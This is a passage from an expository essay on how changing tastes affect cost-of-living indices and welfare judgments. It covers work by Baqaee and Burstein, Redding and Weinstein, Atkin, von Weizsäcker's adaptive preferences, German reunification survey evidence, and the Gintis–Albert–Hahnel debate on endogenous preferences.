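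The 46% is an extreme case, since prices surely explain some of the shift. It also combines two causes, only one of which is a change of taste. Baqaee and Burstein can treat the two together because both distort chained indices in the same way. Even their term "taste shocks" covers more than changes of taste, since it includes anything other than prices and incomes that shifts demand, such as age and illness.

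Their second application uses barcode records of purchases by 40,000 to 60,000 American households from 2004 to 2019. It includes only products on sale throughout the period being compared, and takes an elasticity of substitution of 4.5 from earlier studies. Judged by 2019 tastes, inflation was about 1 percentage point higher than the chained index implied between 2018 and 2019, and 4.3 points higher over the whole period, because prices tended to rise most for products that people had come to want more. These estimates are rather fragile, since a higher elasticity widens the gap, and Baqaee and Burstein's August 2021 draft put the one-year gap at 0.5 points.

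Martin, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found a gap in the same direction. For food and drink, indices based on later tastes rose an average of 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points a year faster than those based on initial tastes, depending on the category. When he repeated this with the broad categories of the official consumer price index, the choice of tastes made little difference. People's preferences between two brands of yogurt seem to change much more than their preferences between food and clothing. The bureau's chained index uses a formula that approximates the result for tastes midway between the two dates.

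In the Covid-19 recession, it mattered which tastes were used to measure welfare, even over a few months. Baqaee and Burstein simulated the fall in welfare from early 2020 to May 2020. The results below are from the version of their model in which industries find it hardest to replace one input with another.

| | Pre-pandemic tastes | Pandemic tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Value to households of the change in prices and incomes | −11.7% | −13.2% |
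| Value of the change in what the economy could produce | −16.2% | −10.1% |

Switching to pandemic tastes makes the loss bigger in the first row, since the things households now wanted had become more expensive, partly because everybody wanted them at once. It makes the loss much smaller in the second row, since the economy had mostly lost the capacity to supply things that people now wanted less, such as transport. Chained real consumption fell by 12.1%, which matches none of the four figures.

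A person who stopped flying in April 2020 may have had the same tastes as in January but faced a different option, because flying now carried a risk of infection. Baqaee and Burstein also do not claim to measure how much worse off the pandemic itself made people. People did not choose whether to live through it, so their purchases cannot show what they would have paid to avoid it.

### When a purchase is new

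People also start buying things they never bought before. Fisher and Shell were uneasy about the standard treatment of new goods, which assumes that consumers always had preferences about products they had never heard of. Baqaee and Burstein show how much the measured cost of living depends on why the purchase is new. Suppose a product takes 20% of people's later spending, the elasticity of substitution is 2, and no other price has changed. If shops did not stock the product before, its arrival is treated as a fall in price from infinity, and the cost of living drops by 20%. If shops always stocked it at today's price and people have only now come to want it, the cost of living does not change, because people with today's tastes could have bought it all along.

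By this measure, an advertising campaign that makes people want a product already on sale adds nothing to real income, even if it greatly raises sales. But a firm that launches a product and creates the desire for it at the same time gets credit for the whole 20%.

### Counting the change in taste itself

Redding and Weinstein (2019), in *Measuring Aggregate Price Indexes with Taste Shocks*, published in a journal the following year, take the step that Fisher and Shell ruled out. They treat a stronger liking for a product as equivalent to a lower price, much as Stigler and Becker's households divide the price of a jacket by the prestige it yields. If p is a product's price, a its appeal to consumers and σ the elasticity of substitution, the cost of one unit of satisfaction is

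P = [Σ (p/a)^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

where the sum runs over all products. They let a change over time and compare P at the two dates, each with its own tastes.

Redding and Weinstein's complaint about earlier practice is fair. The Sato-Vartia index, a standard index of this family, assumes constant tastes but weights prices by actual spending, which reflects any changes in taste. They also have evidence that their estimated taste shifts are more than noise, since the shifts track a marketing firm's separate surveys of how consumers regard brands. Manufacturers normally give an altered product a new barcode, so quality within a barcode should stay the same. They conclude that the Sato-Vartia index overstates the rise in the cost of living by 0.4 percentage points a year on average.

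Purchases reveal only relative appeal. If every product became twice as appealing, people would buy the same things, but P would halve. To fix the overall level of appeal, Redding and Weinstein assume that its geometric mean across products does not change. Suppose Grace has an elasticity of 2 and moves from 50/50 to 20/80 while both prices stay the same. Any index that uses one set of tastes is then 1.00. The table gives the value of an index that counts the change in taste.

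| What the economist assumes did not change | Cost-of-living index |
|---|---|
| The appeal of beef | 0.40 |
| The appeal of chicken | 1.60 |
| The geometric mean of the two | 0.80 |
| A mean that uses Sato-Vartia weights | 1.00 |

Every row fits Grace's purchases perfectly. In the first, chicken has become four times as appealing, and in the second, beef has lost three-quarters of its appeal. The third row uses Redding and Weinstein's assumption, which sounds neutral. At constant prices, it makes the cost of living fall whenever people concentrate their spending on fewer products and rise whenever they spread it out. Redding and Weinstein defend the assumption as a choice of units, in line with the usual statistical practice of giving demand shocks a mean of zero. They also test other kinds of mean, and say that an economist who knew one product's appeal had not changed could use that product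 instead.

Kurtzon (2020), in *The Problem with Normalizing Preferences that Change in a Cost-of-Living Index*, argues that an economist can get any result he likes by choosing the normalisation. For example, one based on the Sato-Vartia weights gives the Sato-Vartia index and a bias of exactly zero. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, so the dispute is continuing. Martin adds that the method treats satisfaction as a quantity that an economist can compare across tastes, a much stronger assumption than price indices normally need. When he applied the method to his food data, changes in taste far outweighed changes in price, and low or moderate increases in the cost of living became declines.

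Redding and Weinstein find that standard indices overstate inflation, while Baqaee and Burstein, using the same kind of barcode data, find that these indices understate it. The results are compatible because they answer different questions. Baqaee and Burstein ask what the price changes were worth to people with today's tastes. Redding and Weinstein also count the gain from having today's tastes, though their data cannot show how large it is. Fisher and McGowan wanted to count the same kind of gain for advertising.

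### Childhood foods and the gains from trade

The consequences are more serious for people who have barely enough to eat. In *Trade, Tastes, and Nutrition in India*, Atkin (2013) added habit to a standard model of trade, so that people grow up to favour the foods they ate as children. Where soil and climate suit rice, for example, rice is cheap and children eat a lot of it. After some generations, people in every region prefer whatever grows well nearby. When the regions start to trade, each exports its local crop, which raises the local price of the food its people prefer.

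An economist who assumes that everybody has the same tastes will miss the losses of households that prefer their local staple. Suppose trade raises the price of rice by 25% in a rice district and cuts the price of wheat by 20%. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a household that spends equally on the two has a price index of 1.00 and loses nothing, but a local household that spends 80% on rice has an index of 1.14. In a wheat district, where the price changes and spending shares are reversed, households also face a 14% rise. The country as a whole may well spend equally on rice and wheat, in which case an index based on national spending would be 1.00 in both districts and miss these losses.

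People also earn income from trade, and a farmer who sells rice gains from its higher price. Atkin therefore concludes only that ignoring the link between tastes and local growing conditions overstates how much freer trade in food improves nutrition in the short run. In the working paper, Atkin adds that ignoring this link can hide a fall in calories for labourers, who have to buy their food and may have no crop to sell.

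Atkin tested the model on household surveys from across India, comparing regions with one another and people who had moved between states with their new neighbours. The regional comparison is hard to interpret because people eat more rice where it is cheap, whatever their tastes. Migrants provide a cleaner test because they face the same prices as their neighbours but grew up with different food. Atkin found that their favourite foods tended to be more expensive in their new state, and that the effect on their diets did not disappear until two generations after migration. But migrants could differ from their neighbours in other ways. A family may keep eating rice because it never learned to make good bread, which Stigler and Becker would call a difference in skill, not taste.

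This case also differs from Ann's in its delay of two generations. In the rice district, the initial and later tastes belong largely to different people, so an analyst can count the parents' losses by the parents' tastes and their grandchildren's gains by the grandchildren's. She does not have to decide which of one person's two rankings is right, but she must forecast the grandchildren's tastes, which will depend on whether the trade goes ahead.

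*The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2013) also uses nutrition to put a figure on a loss that an efficiency test leaves out. The worst-affected migrants were households in which both husband and wife had moved to a village where the foods they preferred were poorly suited to local prices. They would have consumed 7% more calories with their neighbours' preferences. An efficiency test shows no loss here, because these households are buying the food they like best out of what they can afford. Calories provide a measure that does not change with people's tastes, but only because somebody has decided that calories are what counts. That is easy to accept for a family short of food, but a well-fed family may prefer the dishes they grew up with to the extra calories.

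## Habits and the conditions for a consistent ranking

Calories are a standard that somebody has to choose on other people's behalf. Von Weizsäcker wanted a standard based on people's own preferences, even while those preferences are changing. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) recalls that he published a first version in 1971 for a world with two goods, and that nobody followed it up because many theorists doubted it would extend to more. He has since extended it to more than two goods. He claims that welfare economics can still work when habit changes people's tastes, so long as habit makes them fonder of what they already have.

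### When habit favours what people have

Suppose a woman consumes the same basket of goods, x, for a long time. Von Weizsäcker assumes that her tastes settle down, whatever they were at the start, and he calls the tastes she ends up with the preferences induced by x. Her preferences are adaptive if the following holds for any two baskets x and y:

if she prefers y to x when she is used to x, she also prefers y to x when she is used to y.

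He requires the same of the relation "likes at least as much as". Fixed tastes meet the condition automatically, so ordinary welfare economics is a special case of his theory. Ann's preferences also meet it, since she never wants to leave the state she is used to. Ben's do not, because he wants the service only until he has it.

Von Weizsäcker's example of a loop like Ben's is a man who sells his piano for €500, misses it, and gladly pays €700 for another just like it. If somebody then gives him €200, he is back where he began. Von Weizsäcker thinks such tastes must be rare, because people learn from losses like this and because traders would have exploited anyone who didn't. He also has to account for the ordinary wish for variety, since a person who ate meat yesterday may want fish today. He does this by measuring consumption over periods long enough for such cycles to average out. That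 works for meals, but less well for a song or a hairstyle that people tire of permanently.

A list of baskets is an improving sequence if the person prefers each basket to the one before it, judged by the tastes that the earlier basket induced. Von Weizsäcker aims to show that no improving sequence leads back to its starting point. Otherwise a person could feel that her life was improving at every step and still end up with the basket she started with.

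Adaptive preferences do not guarantee this by themselves. He gives a counterexample with three baskets, which could just as well be three towns:

| Where Frank lives | His ranking of the towns, best first |
|---|---|
| Aix | Bath, Aix, Cork |
| Bath | Cork, Bath, Aix |
| Cork | Aix, Cork, Bath |

Frank moves from Aix to Bath, from Bath to Cork, and from Cork back to Aix. Each time he prefers the new town to the old one both before and after the move, so his preferences are adaptive, yet he has gone in a circle. To rule out such circles, von Weizsäcker has to assume that tastes vary smoothly from one basket of goods to the next. That assumption makes sense for goods that people can have a little more or less of, but it is of little help with towns, because there are no intermediate options between them.

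### Coffee and tea

Von Weizsäcker illustrates the theory with two goods, which we can take to be coffee and tea. Let x and y be the cups of each that Helen drinks in a month, and let w be the ratio of coffee to tea that she is used to. For one set of values that he uses, her preferences are

u = −(w/x + 1/y)

so the more coffee she is used to, the more weight coffee gets. (His 2013 draft drops an exponent between the utility function and the demand equation. This form fits the demand equation, from which his results follow.)

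If a cup of coffee costs p times as much as a cup of tea, Helen buys √(w/p) cups of coffee for each cup of tea. Suppose the two cost the same and she drinks equal amounts, and then coffee falls to a quarter of the price of tea. At first she buys twice as much coffee as tea. As she gets used to this, w rises until she buys four times as much coffee as tea. Her elasticity of substitution is one half in the short run and 1 in the long run.

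Von Weizsäcker treats a stronger response in the long run than in the short run as a sign of adaptive preferences, and he cites a large empirical literature on habit that finds this pattern. But he counts almost any cause of persistence as adaptive, including learning about a product, the cost of switching to another and the tendency to stay with a default. The evidence therefore supports his hypothesis about behaviour but does not show how often people's tastes changed.

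If Helen is used to x₀ cups of coffee and y₀ cups of tea, she prefers a new basket (x, y) exactly when

x₀/x + y₀/y < 2

The table applies this to four moves, assuming that her tastes catch up after each one.

| Move (coffee, tea) | Old coffee ÷ new coffee | Old tea ÷ new tea | Sum | Does she want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 40) to (32, 20) | 0.31 | 2.00 | 2.31 | No |
| (10, 40) to (18, 28) | 0.56 | 1.43 | 1.98 | Yes |
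| (18, 28) to (32, 20) | 0.56 | 1.40 | 1.96 | Yes |
| (32, 20) to (10, 40) | 3.20 | 0.50 | 3.70 | No |

Like Ann, Helen refuses to switch directly from 10 coffees and 40 teas to 32 coffees and 20 teas, or to switch directly back. But she will move to 32 coffees and 20 teas in two steps if she has time to get used to 18 coffees and 28 teas on the way.

No series of steps that Helen welcomes will take her back to her starting basket. The sum of two positive numbers is never less than twice the square root of their product, so the condition can hold only if xy is greater than x₀y₀. Every step she welcomes therefore raises the product of her coffee and her tea, in this case from 400 to 504 to 640. She can also reach any basket with a higher product if the steps are small enough. The product therefore ranks all her baskets in the same order whatever she is used to.

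### The general results

Theorem 1 states that adaptive preferences rule out circular improving sequences. Von Weizsäcker proves it for a simplified model in which tastes catch up with consumption after one period, and he needs some further assumptions:

- **Continuity:** a very small change in a basket or in tastes does not reverse a strict preference.
- **Non-satiation:** whatever her tastes, a person prefers a basket that has more of everything.
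- **Regularity:** with two goods, take the curves of equally liked baskets that pass through a given basket under two different sets of tastes. They either coincide or meet nowhere else.
- **More than two goods:** if x, y and z form an improving sequence, some weighted average of x and z can replace y as the middle step.

It is easy to see why the theorem should hold if a number U(x; q) can measure a person's satisfaction with basket x under tastes q, and if she always gets most out of a basket once she is used to it. Let q₀ be the tastes induced by x₀, q₁ those induced by x₁, and so on. Along an improving sequence,

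U(x₀; q₀) < U(x₁; q₀) ≤ U(x₁; q₁) < U(x₂; q₁) ≤ U(x₂; q₂) …

A consumer's satisfaction rises when she moves to a basket she prefers and does not fall while she gets used to it, so it can't return to its starting value and she can't return to her starting basket. Von Weizsäcker offers this argument as an aid to intuition, because it compares satisfaction under different tastes, which modern theory doesn't allow. His full proof avoids such comparisons and relies on the regularity assumptions. He has not found a proof from the same assumptions for tastes that change gradually, so he adds the assumption that satisfaction with an unchanging basket, measured on an index built from the long-run ranking, never falls as tastes adjust to it.

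Theorem 2 is a converse. It assumes that no improving sequence is circular and that a person with a given budget always ends up buying the same basket, whatever her initial tastes. Given continuity and non-satiation, her preferences must then be adaptive, and there is a fixed function V such that an improving sequence leads from basket x to basket y if and only if V(y) > V(x). For Helen, V is the product of the quantities of the two goods.

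The proof starts from long-run purchases. Suppose a person ends up with y on a budget that could also have bought x. If she gets that budget when she is used to x, she can still afford last period's basket each period, so she buys something she likes at least as much, and her purchases approach y. Von Weizsäcker shows that an improving sequence must therefore lead from x to y. If improving sequences never form a circle, her long-run choices can't either. By a theorem of Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker, one fixed utility function could then have produced those choices.

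Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, combines the two theorems to show that improving sequences are free of circles, and so can serve as a basis for welfare economics, if and only if preferences are adaptive. A higher V means only that a person could get there by steps she would welcome. Although V looks like a utility function, it does not measure how well off she is. Von Weizsäcker notes that one can construct the same kind of function for people who always want what they lack. For them, a lower value means they could reach that basket by a series of changes for the worse, but steps they welcome can also lower the value. Orderly long-run demand is therefore not enough to show that welcome steps always lead to higher values.

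### From one person to a public project

If Helen welcomes a move beforehand, she will also approve of it afterwards, which matters for cost-benefit analysis. Theorem 3 extends this property to public projects that an analyst studies in isolation, taking the rest of the economy into account only through the project's costs.

Let x be the course of the economy without the project, y the course that planners expect with it, and z the course it actually takes once people's tastes and behaviour have changed. According to the theorem, if society prefers y to x by its initial tastes, it will prefer z to x by the tastes that come with z. Von Weizsäcker assumes that preferences are adaptive, so society still prefers y to x after y has begun to change people's tastes. People then turn y into z by their own free choices, and he takes as an axiom that society prefers the result of such choices. A further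 axiom counts a society that accepts the project as preferring z to x even by its initial tastes, whether or not it would have accepted a direct move to z. Because preferences are adaptive, society still prefers z to x by the tastes that come with z.

The further axiom assumes much of what a sceptic would want proved. Helen welcomes 18 coffees and 28 teas but refuses 32 coffees and 20 teas, and a similar axiom would treat her consent to the first as a preference for the second. Von Weizsäcker defends the further axiom on grounds of freedom. He thinks that once society has approved a project, it must accept whatever people do with it within their rights, and he acknowledges that this departs from judging policies by their results alone.

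This defence works only if the rights are suitable. He requires that anyone who changes their behaviour within their rights gain at least as much as everyone else together loses, and he calls rights that meet this standard "pragmatically compossible". Good traffic rules are his main example. An unregulated monopoly does not meet it, and he has considerable doubts about social networks.

He infers that society's preferences are adaptive from changes in how people value individual goods. People come to place a higher value on the goods a project supplies and a lower value on those it displaces, while other goods matter only through the money the project uses up. An approved bridge will therefore probably be too small by later tastes, because people chose its size before they were used to having it.

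### Whether the end of a welcome path is better

Von Weizsäcker relies on what he calls the Improvement Axiom to treat the higher of two baskets as the better one. The axiom is that people who can either stay where they are or follow an improving sequence from the same starting point will prefer the sequence, even knowing that their tastes will change, provided they expect that it won't lead them back to the start. He considers this a weak assumption and says it is the only place where he compares one set of tastes with another.

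In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014), a published comment on von Weizsäcker's theory, the economist Christoph Vanberg accepts that adaptive preferences capture something important about human psychology. He finds the axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for drinking and smoking, which also grow by habit. Smoking is a difficult case for the theory. If each extra cigarette was an improvement by the smoker's tastes at the time, V is higher for him now than when he did not smoke. If he could also quit by steps he welcomed, a series of improvements would have returned him to where he started, and the theorems would not apply to his preferences.

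Vanberg also points out that the axiom is about sequences of baskets, while V ranks the baskets themselves. Helen may prefer moving gradually from 10 coffees and 40 teas to 32 and 20 over staying at 10 and 40 for ever. That doesn't make 32 and 20 the better basket, though Vanberg thinks von Weizsäcker tacitly assumes it does. An official who accepted the ranking could use it to justify moving Helen straight to 32 and 20 against her will, much as a parent forces a child to play the piano. Von Weizsäcker prefers to leave such leaps to entrepreneurs, whose products nobody has to buy, but Ann can't refuse the service that comes with her flat.

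Vanberg's remaining objection is that von Weizsäcker may not need a ranking. The objection uses a distinction from another economist, Viktor Vanberg, between "utility individualism", which judges policies by how well they serve people's interests, and "choice individualism", which asks that people be allowed to choose for themselves. Von Weizsäcker writes that a free person's choice is legitimate simply because it is hers. If that is his standard, Vanberg argues, it holds whether or not preferences are adaptive, and nobody has to work out which basket is truly better. This seems right about what Helen drinks, but it is less helpful with a bridge, which the whole town either gets or doesn't, so someone still has to compare the two outcomes.

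### More than one place to settle

Theorem 2 assumes that a person with a given budget always settles on the same basket, and von Weizsäcker admits that this may be false. Suppose she could settle at either A or B on the same budget, and V is higher at B. If she is at A, no small change that she can afford looks like an improvement, so she stays. She might get close to B by borrowing to spend more than her budget for a while, then stopping just short of B so that she can repay the debt. In practice, she probably won't know that this is possible.

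He suggests health care works like this. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for it, and no government could get voters to accept one of the others. He guesses that V differs between the three systems, so that two of the countries would gain by changing. But V summarises how particular people would respond to habit, so the guess depends on the three populations responding in much the same way.

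The theorems also assume that a person's tastes depend only on her own past consumption. Von Weizsäcker thinks that imitation fits the theory, because if a good becomes more attractive when the neighbours buy it, a price cut will again have a larger effect in the long run than at first. But he considers the welfare economics of imitation more complicated, since the ways people influence one another also change, for example with information technology. Competition for status raises a further difficulty, because if Helen's neighbours care about having more than she does, her gains make them worse off.

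Von Weizsäcker's open-access book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) takes the theory further into these areas. It adds chapters on imitation, advertising and externalities (effects on people outside a transaction), and a social welfare function for people with adaptive preferences. Another chapter covers non-convex preferences, which can let a person's choices settle at either of two points. That chapter's subtitle, "Phishing for Phools", is also the title of a book by George Akerlof and Robert Shiller about sellers who profit from people's weaknesses.

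### People who learn to want less

Philosophers usually mean something more troubling by "adaptive preferences". Jon Elster's model was the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He objected that such a change of mind happens without the person's awareness, and contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want different things. Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who grow up without education or equal rights. Von Weizsäcker considers Elster's sense of the term closely related to his own.

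His theory handles some of these cases better than a test based on later tastes. Suppose a government rations coffee and hands out tea, forcing Helen from 32 coffees and 20 teas to 10 coffees and 40 teas. She resents the change at first, but once she is used to it she would refuse to go straight back. A test based on her later tastes would approve of the rationing. Under his theory, her V falls from 640 to 400 and stays there however well she adapts.

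The theory is harder to apply to someone who never had the choice. Suppose Rosa grew up in a village where girls did not go to school, and says she would not give up a morning's wages for a class. If she would try a free hour a week, and each hour made her want the next, V would rank an education above her present life even though she now turns it down. But she may refuse the free hour too. Nobody has seen what she would do with more opportunities, so an economist would have to estimate her V from other people, perhaps women in a village with a school, and assume that Rosa's tastes would develop as theirs did.

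Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences of this kind are rational. A climber who loses a leg, takes up woodcarving and comes to like it better has adjusted his wants to what he can do, and it would be odd to tell him that he is mistaken. Bruckner distinguishes good cases from bad by asking whether the person endorses the preference. The climber presumably does, but Rosa may also endorse hers if the people who kept her out of school taught her that school was no place for a girl.

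Both of them have adaptive preferences in von Weizsäcker's sense, so his condition cannot distinguish between them either. Sen and Nussbaum would compare what each of them is able to do and be. That standard doesn't change with Rosa's tastes, but like a calorie count, it comes from outside her preferences. Von Weizsäcker built his theory to avoid relying on such standards.

### A patient seller

A seller could take advantage of habit. Suppose he wants to move Helen from 10 coffees and 40 teas to 20 coffees and 21 teas, which raises V from 400 to 420. She refuses if he proposes this outright, but she welcomes every step if he gets there in ten steps of equal proportions and lets her get used to each one. By her new tastes, her old basket would have to be 26% larger to be as good as the new one, but by her old tastes she is as badly off as if he had taken away a sixth of both her drinks.

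The seller has met every condition in the theorems, which do not depend on who chose the steps or why. Helen's later approval does not show whether the new basket is good for her or the seller is merely good at forming habits, because with adaptive preferences we would expect her to approve in either case.

Von Weizsäcker proposes a limit on advertising to people who could settle in more than one place. He would consider an advertisement illegitimate if it kept a customer at A when she would otherwise have settled at the better B, and he thinks cigarette advertising may do this. To apply the test, a regulator would have to know where the customer would have settled without the advertising. The test would also fail to rule out what Helen's seller did, because he moved her to a higher V. If a campaign changes how quickly or strongly people form habits, V itself may differ with and without the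 campaign, and the analyst would again have to choose a baseline.

Von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co‐evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, relies on competition to make people's influence on one another's preferences legitimate. At the second step, a rival could warn Helen where the remaining eight steps were leading. If he waited until the tenth step and offered her the old bundle of 10 coffees and 40 teas, she would turn him down.

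## Schools, workplaces and economic systems that form tastes

Helen could turn the seller down, but people have much less say in how schools, employers and governments shape their tastes, and these influences can last for decades. The effect of a whole economic system is hard to measure because countries with different systems usually differed in other ways beforehand. Germany between 1945 and 1990 is a partial exception, since the Allies divided the country without asking Germans which system they preferred.

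### Forty-five years apart

In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006), a draft of their 2007 article, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used this division to test whether communism changed what people wanted from the state. Their data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. The five answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces", and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted the first two as support for state provision. They classed people as East German if they had lived in the East before reunification, even if they had since moved, and adjusted for age, education, occupation, family size and household income.

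In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to support state provision, depending on the question. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by between 2.3 and 6.9 points. At that pace, it would have closed 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. The projection now looks optimistic, because the gap remained when interviewers asked the same questions in 2017, and people who had answered all three times showed no clear convergence after 2002.

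Some of the gap reflects economic self-interest rather than tastes. The East was poorer after reunification and received large transfers from the rest of the country, so its residents had more to gain from a generous state. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimate that these regional transfers account for about a quarter of the gap. They also found that East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions determine what a person can achieve. Someone with that belief may support state pensions without having different tastes from anyone else, and the survey cannot fully separate beliefs from tastes.

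The comparison also assumes that East and West Germans were alike before 1945, but *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that many social and economic statistics already differed across the later border before the war. It also shows that the war and the occupying armies affected the two sides differently, and that a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left differed systematically from those who stayed. If people who disliked a strong state were more likely to leave, the East would have become more pro-state even if nobody changed their mind.

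Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln answer this kind of worry partly by comparing age groups. The gap between East and West was 21 to 49 points among people born in or before 1930, but only 3 to 11 among those born after 1975, as one would expect if each year under communism added to the effect. Selective emigration could produce a similar pattern, though, because only the older generations had the chance to leave before 1961. The better evidence is that the same individuals moved towards Western views between 1997 and 2002, which emigration forty years earlier can't explain. This suggests that living under a new system changes what people want, even if nobody can say exactly how much of the 1997 gap was due to the old one.

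An efficiency test could therefore give different results for the same reform in Leipzig and in Cologne. If an analyst asked people in both cities what they would pay to keep state pensions, their answers would partly reflect the systems they grew up with. Because the survey counted supporters without recording how much they would pay, it cannot show whether the difference is large enough to change the test's result.

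### How an institution changes tastes

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed the evidence on how markets and other economic institutions shape what people want. He distinguished this from the ordinary effect of incentives. A waiter who smiles for a tip is responding to an incentive. If he also becomes more cheerful at home, his preferences have changed, because the new behaviour continues outside the situation that produced it.

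Bowles identifies five kinds of effect. Institutions frame choices, and people choose differently from the same set of options depending on whether a market seems to have produced it. Payment can alter the satisfaction people get from doing something well or by their own decision. Institutions also affect which norms survive, because they determine who deals with whom and how often, and therefore whether a good reputation is worth having. The tasks people do at work influence their values and psychology. Finally, institutions affect how culture passes from one person to another through child rearing, schooling and the tendency to conform. Framing differs from the other four effects because it need not change anyone's tastes, as with the pre-ticked box on Ann's form.

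As evidence that work affects people's attitudes, Bowles cites an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and then asked them about apparently unrelated matters. In less than four hours, the tasks had shifted attitudes on subjects ranging from how to organise a work group to the proper relation between the individual and society. The experiment was too short to show that the new attitudes would last. Bowles concedes that little of the evidence for any of the five effects would convince a confirmed sceptic.

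Employers may deliberately shape their workers' tastes. In the simplest economic models, a contract specifies everything, so a firm has no reason to care what its workers are like. Real employment contracts can't specify how hard someone will work, which depends partly on how they feel about the job. A firm that keeps its workers for decades therefore has both a motive to change their attitudes and the time to do it.

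Bowles thinks that most people acquire most of their preferences unintentionally, as they acquire an accent. Whether markets are efficient depends a great deal on whether he is right.

### Gintis, Pollak and the market for character

The economist Herbert Gintis argued in a 1972 article and a 1974 article on education that the standard case for markets fails when schooling and work develop people's tastes. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* is the fullest account of the debate that followed, though they take part in it and mostly side with Gintis.

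Gintis objected that schools and workplaces prepare people for the economy they will live in. An economist who then uses those people's preferences to justify the economy is making "an arbitrary cut in a system of causal linkages". A close match between what people want and what they get would normally be a sign that the economy serves them, but it could also mean that they have learned to want what is on offer. In that case, it shows only that the system is stable. Gintis also complained that economists treat personal development as a private matter, though they accept that nobody can make steel alone. He saw no great difference between a steel plant and Alcoholics Anonymous, which helps people become what they could not become by themselves.

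Robert Pollak, who studied habits and consumer demand in the 1970s, agreed that changing tastes weaken the case for markets. He wrote that if tastes are malleable enough, the first welfare theorem may just be an instance of the rule that "people come to want what they get". But like Fisher and Shell, he held that economists cannot learn from purchases how a person ranks situations that each come with their own tastes. He therefore thought that economists could say very little about welfare when tastes change, whereas Gintis thought they could say that markets were failing.

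Pollak considered letting people judge for themselves, by asking whether someone who fully understood how a choice would change her would still make it. He accepted that this would be the right standard for people who look ahead, but the people in his models of habit don't. His example was a non-smoker who would refuse to start on three packs a day but works up to it in small steps, as Helen did with her coffee. Pollak attributed this to the man's failure to understand how habits form, and found it hard to combine a far-sighted standard of welfare with a short-sighted account of behaviour.

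Albert and Hahnel take the far-sighted case as their starting point. In their model, a person's satisfaction in each year depends on what she consumes, the work she does and her character at the time, which covers her personality, skills, knowledge and values. Her character depends in turn on her consumption and work in earlier years. She knows all this, and chooses the life with the highest total satisfaction W. For one good q and one character trait c, leaving out any effect on her wages, the condition for her best choice in year t is

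w_t · ∂U_t/∂q_t + Σ w_s · (∂U_s/∂c_s) · (∂c_s/∂q_t) = λ_t · p_t

where U is satisfaction in a given year, w the weight she gives that year, p the price and λ the value to her of an extra dollar, and the sum runs over all later years s. The first term is what she gets from the good now. The sum is what she gets later from having become a different person, and it may be positive or negative. A standard analysis leaves it out. Albert and Hahnel point out that economists once left out the effect of education on later earnings too, and that they corrected that omission without giving up the rest of their theory.

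### Iris's music lessons

Suppose a course of music lessons costs $40 to provide and, because teachers compete, sells for $40. Iris would get $25 of enjoyment from the lessons themselves. A concert next year will cost $10 per seat to put on, and tickets will sell for $10. The concert will be worth $45 to Iris if she has taken the lessons but only $5 if she hasn't, in which case she will stay at home.

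| | Net gain from lessons this year ($) | Net gain from the concert next year ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lessons | −15 | +35 | +20 |
| Lessons, if there is a $25 tax on concert tickets | −15 | +10 | −5 |

If Iris foresees how the lessons will change her, she buys them and ends up $20 better off. Nobody could then make her or the teacher better off without making somebody else worse off, so the market outcome is efficient even though it has changed her tastes. If she doesn't foresee the change, she expects a $15 loss and turns the lessons down. Judged over her whole life, she has missed a Pareto improvement, because she could have paid the teacher $50 instead of $40 and still gained $10. The first welfare theorem remains true by the preferences she acted on, since by those preferences the lessons were a bad buy, but it no longer implies that the market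 outcome was good for her.

The same arithmetic applies to a job that pays $15 less than another but leaves Iris with interests she will enjoy later. It also applies, with the signs reversed, to Pollak's smoker, who gets a small pleasure now and a large loss later.

Albert and Hahnel prove the general result that if people have perfect knowledge and the other usual assumptions hold, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient even when tastes are endogenous. To prove that an equilibrium exists, they must also assume convexity, which roughly rules out cases where each additional unit of something brings more benefit than the last. They admit that this assumption is less plausible when tastes are endogenous, since the tenth music lesson may add more to a person's later enjoyment than the first.

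Gintis argued that such an economy could settle on any of several sets of prices, depending on which prices people expected, and that a planning board should choose among them. Albert and Hahnel take him to mean that some of these outcomes would be inefficient, and correctly reply that none would be. But some could still be better than others. One might produce a nation of concert-goers and another a nation with little interest in music. If both are efficient, the Pareto criterion offers no way to choose between them.

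Albert and Hahnel do not think their theorem vindicates real markets, because it assumes that every price reflects the true cost to society. The last row of the table shows what can happen when a price does not. With a tax of $25 on concert tickets, Iris foresees that lessons will not be worth it and doesn't take them. An analyst who surveys her next year to measure the tax's cost to her will learn that the concert, which costs $10 to put on, is worth only $5 to her. He will conclude that she would not have gone even without the tax, and that it has done her no harm. The tax has in fact cost her $20, but the survey misses this loss because the tax also kept her from forming the taste that would have revealed it.

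Albert and Hahnel claim that endogenous preferences disguise the distortion, and that it snowballs because in a model with many periods people keep adjusting their characters to the distorted price. In their account, the gap between the quantities people consume and the efficient quantities grows. The loss of welfare need not grow at the same rate.

### What foresight has to include

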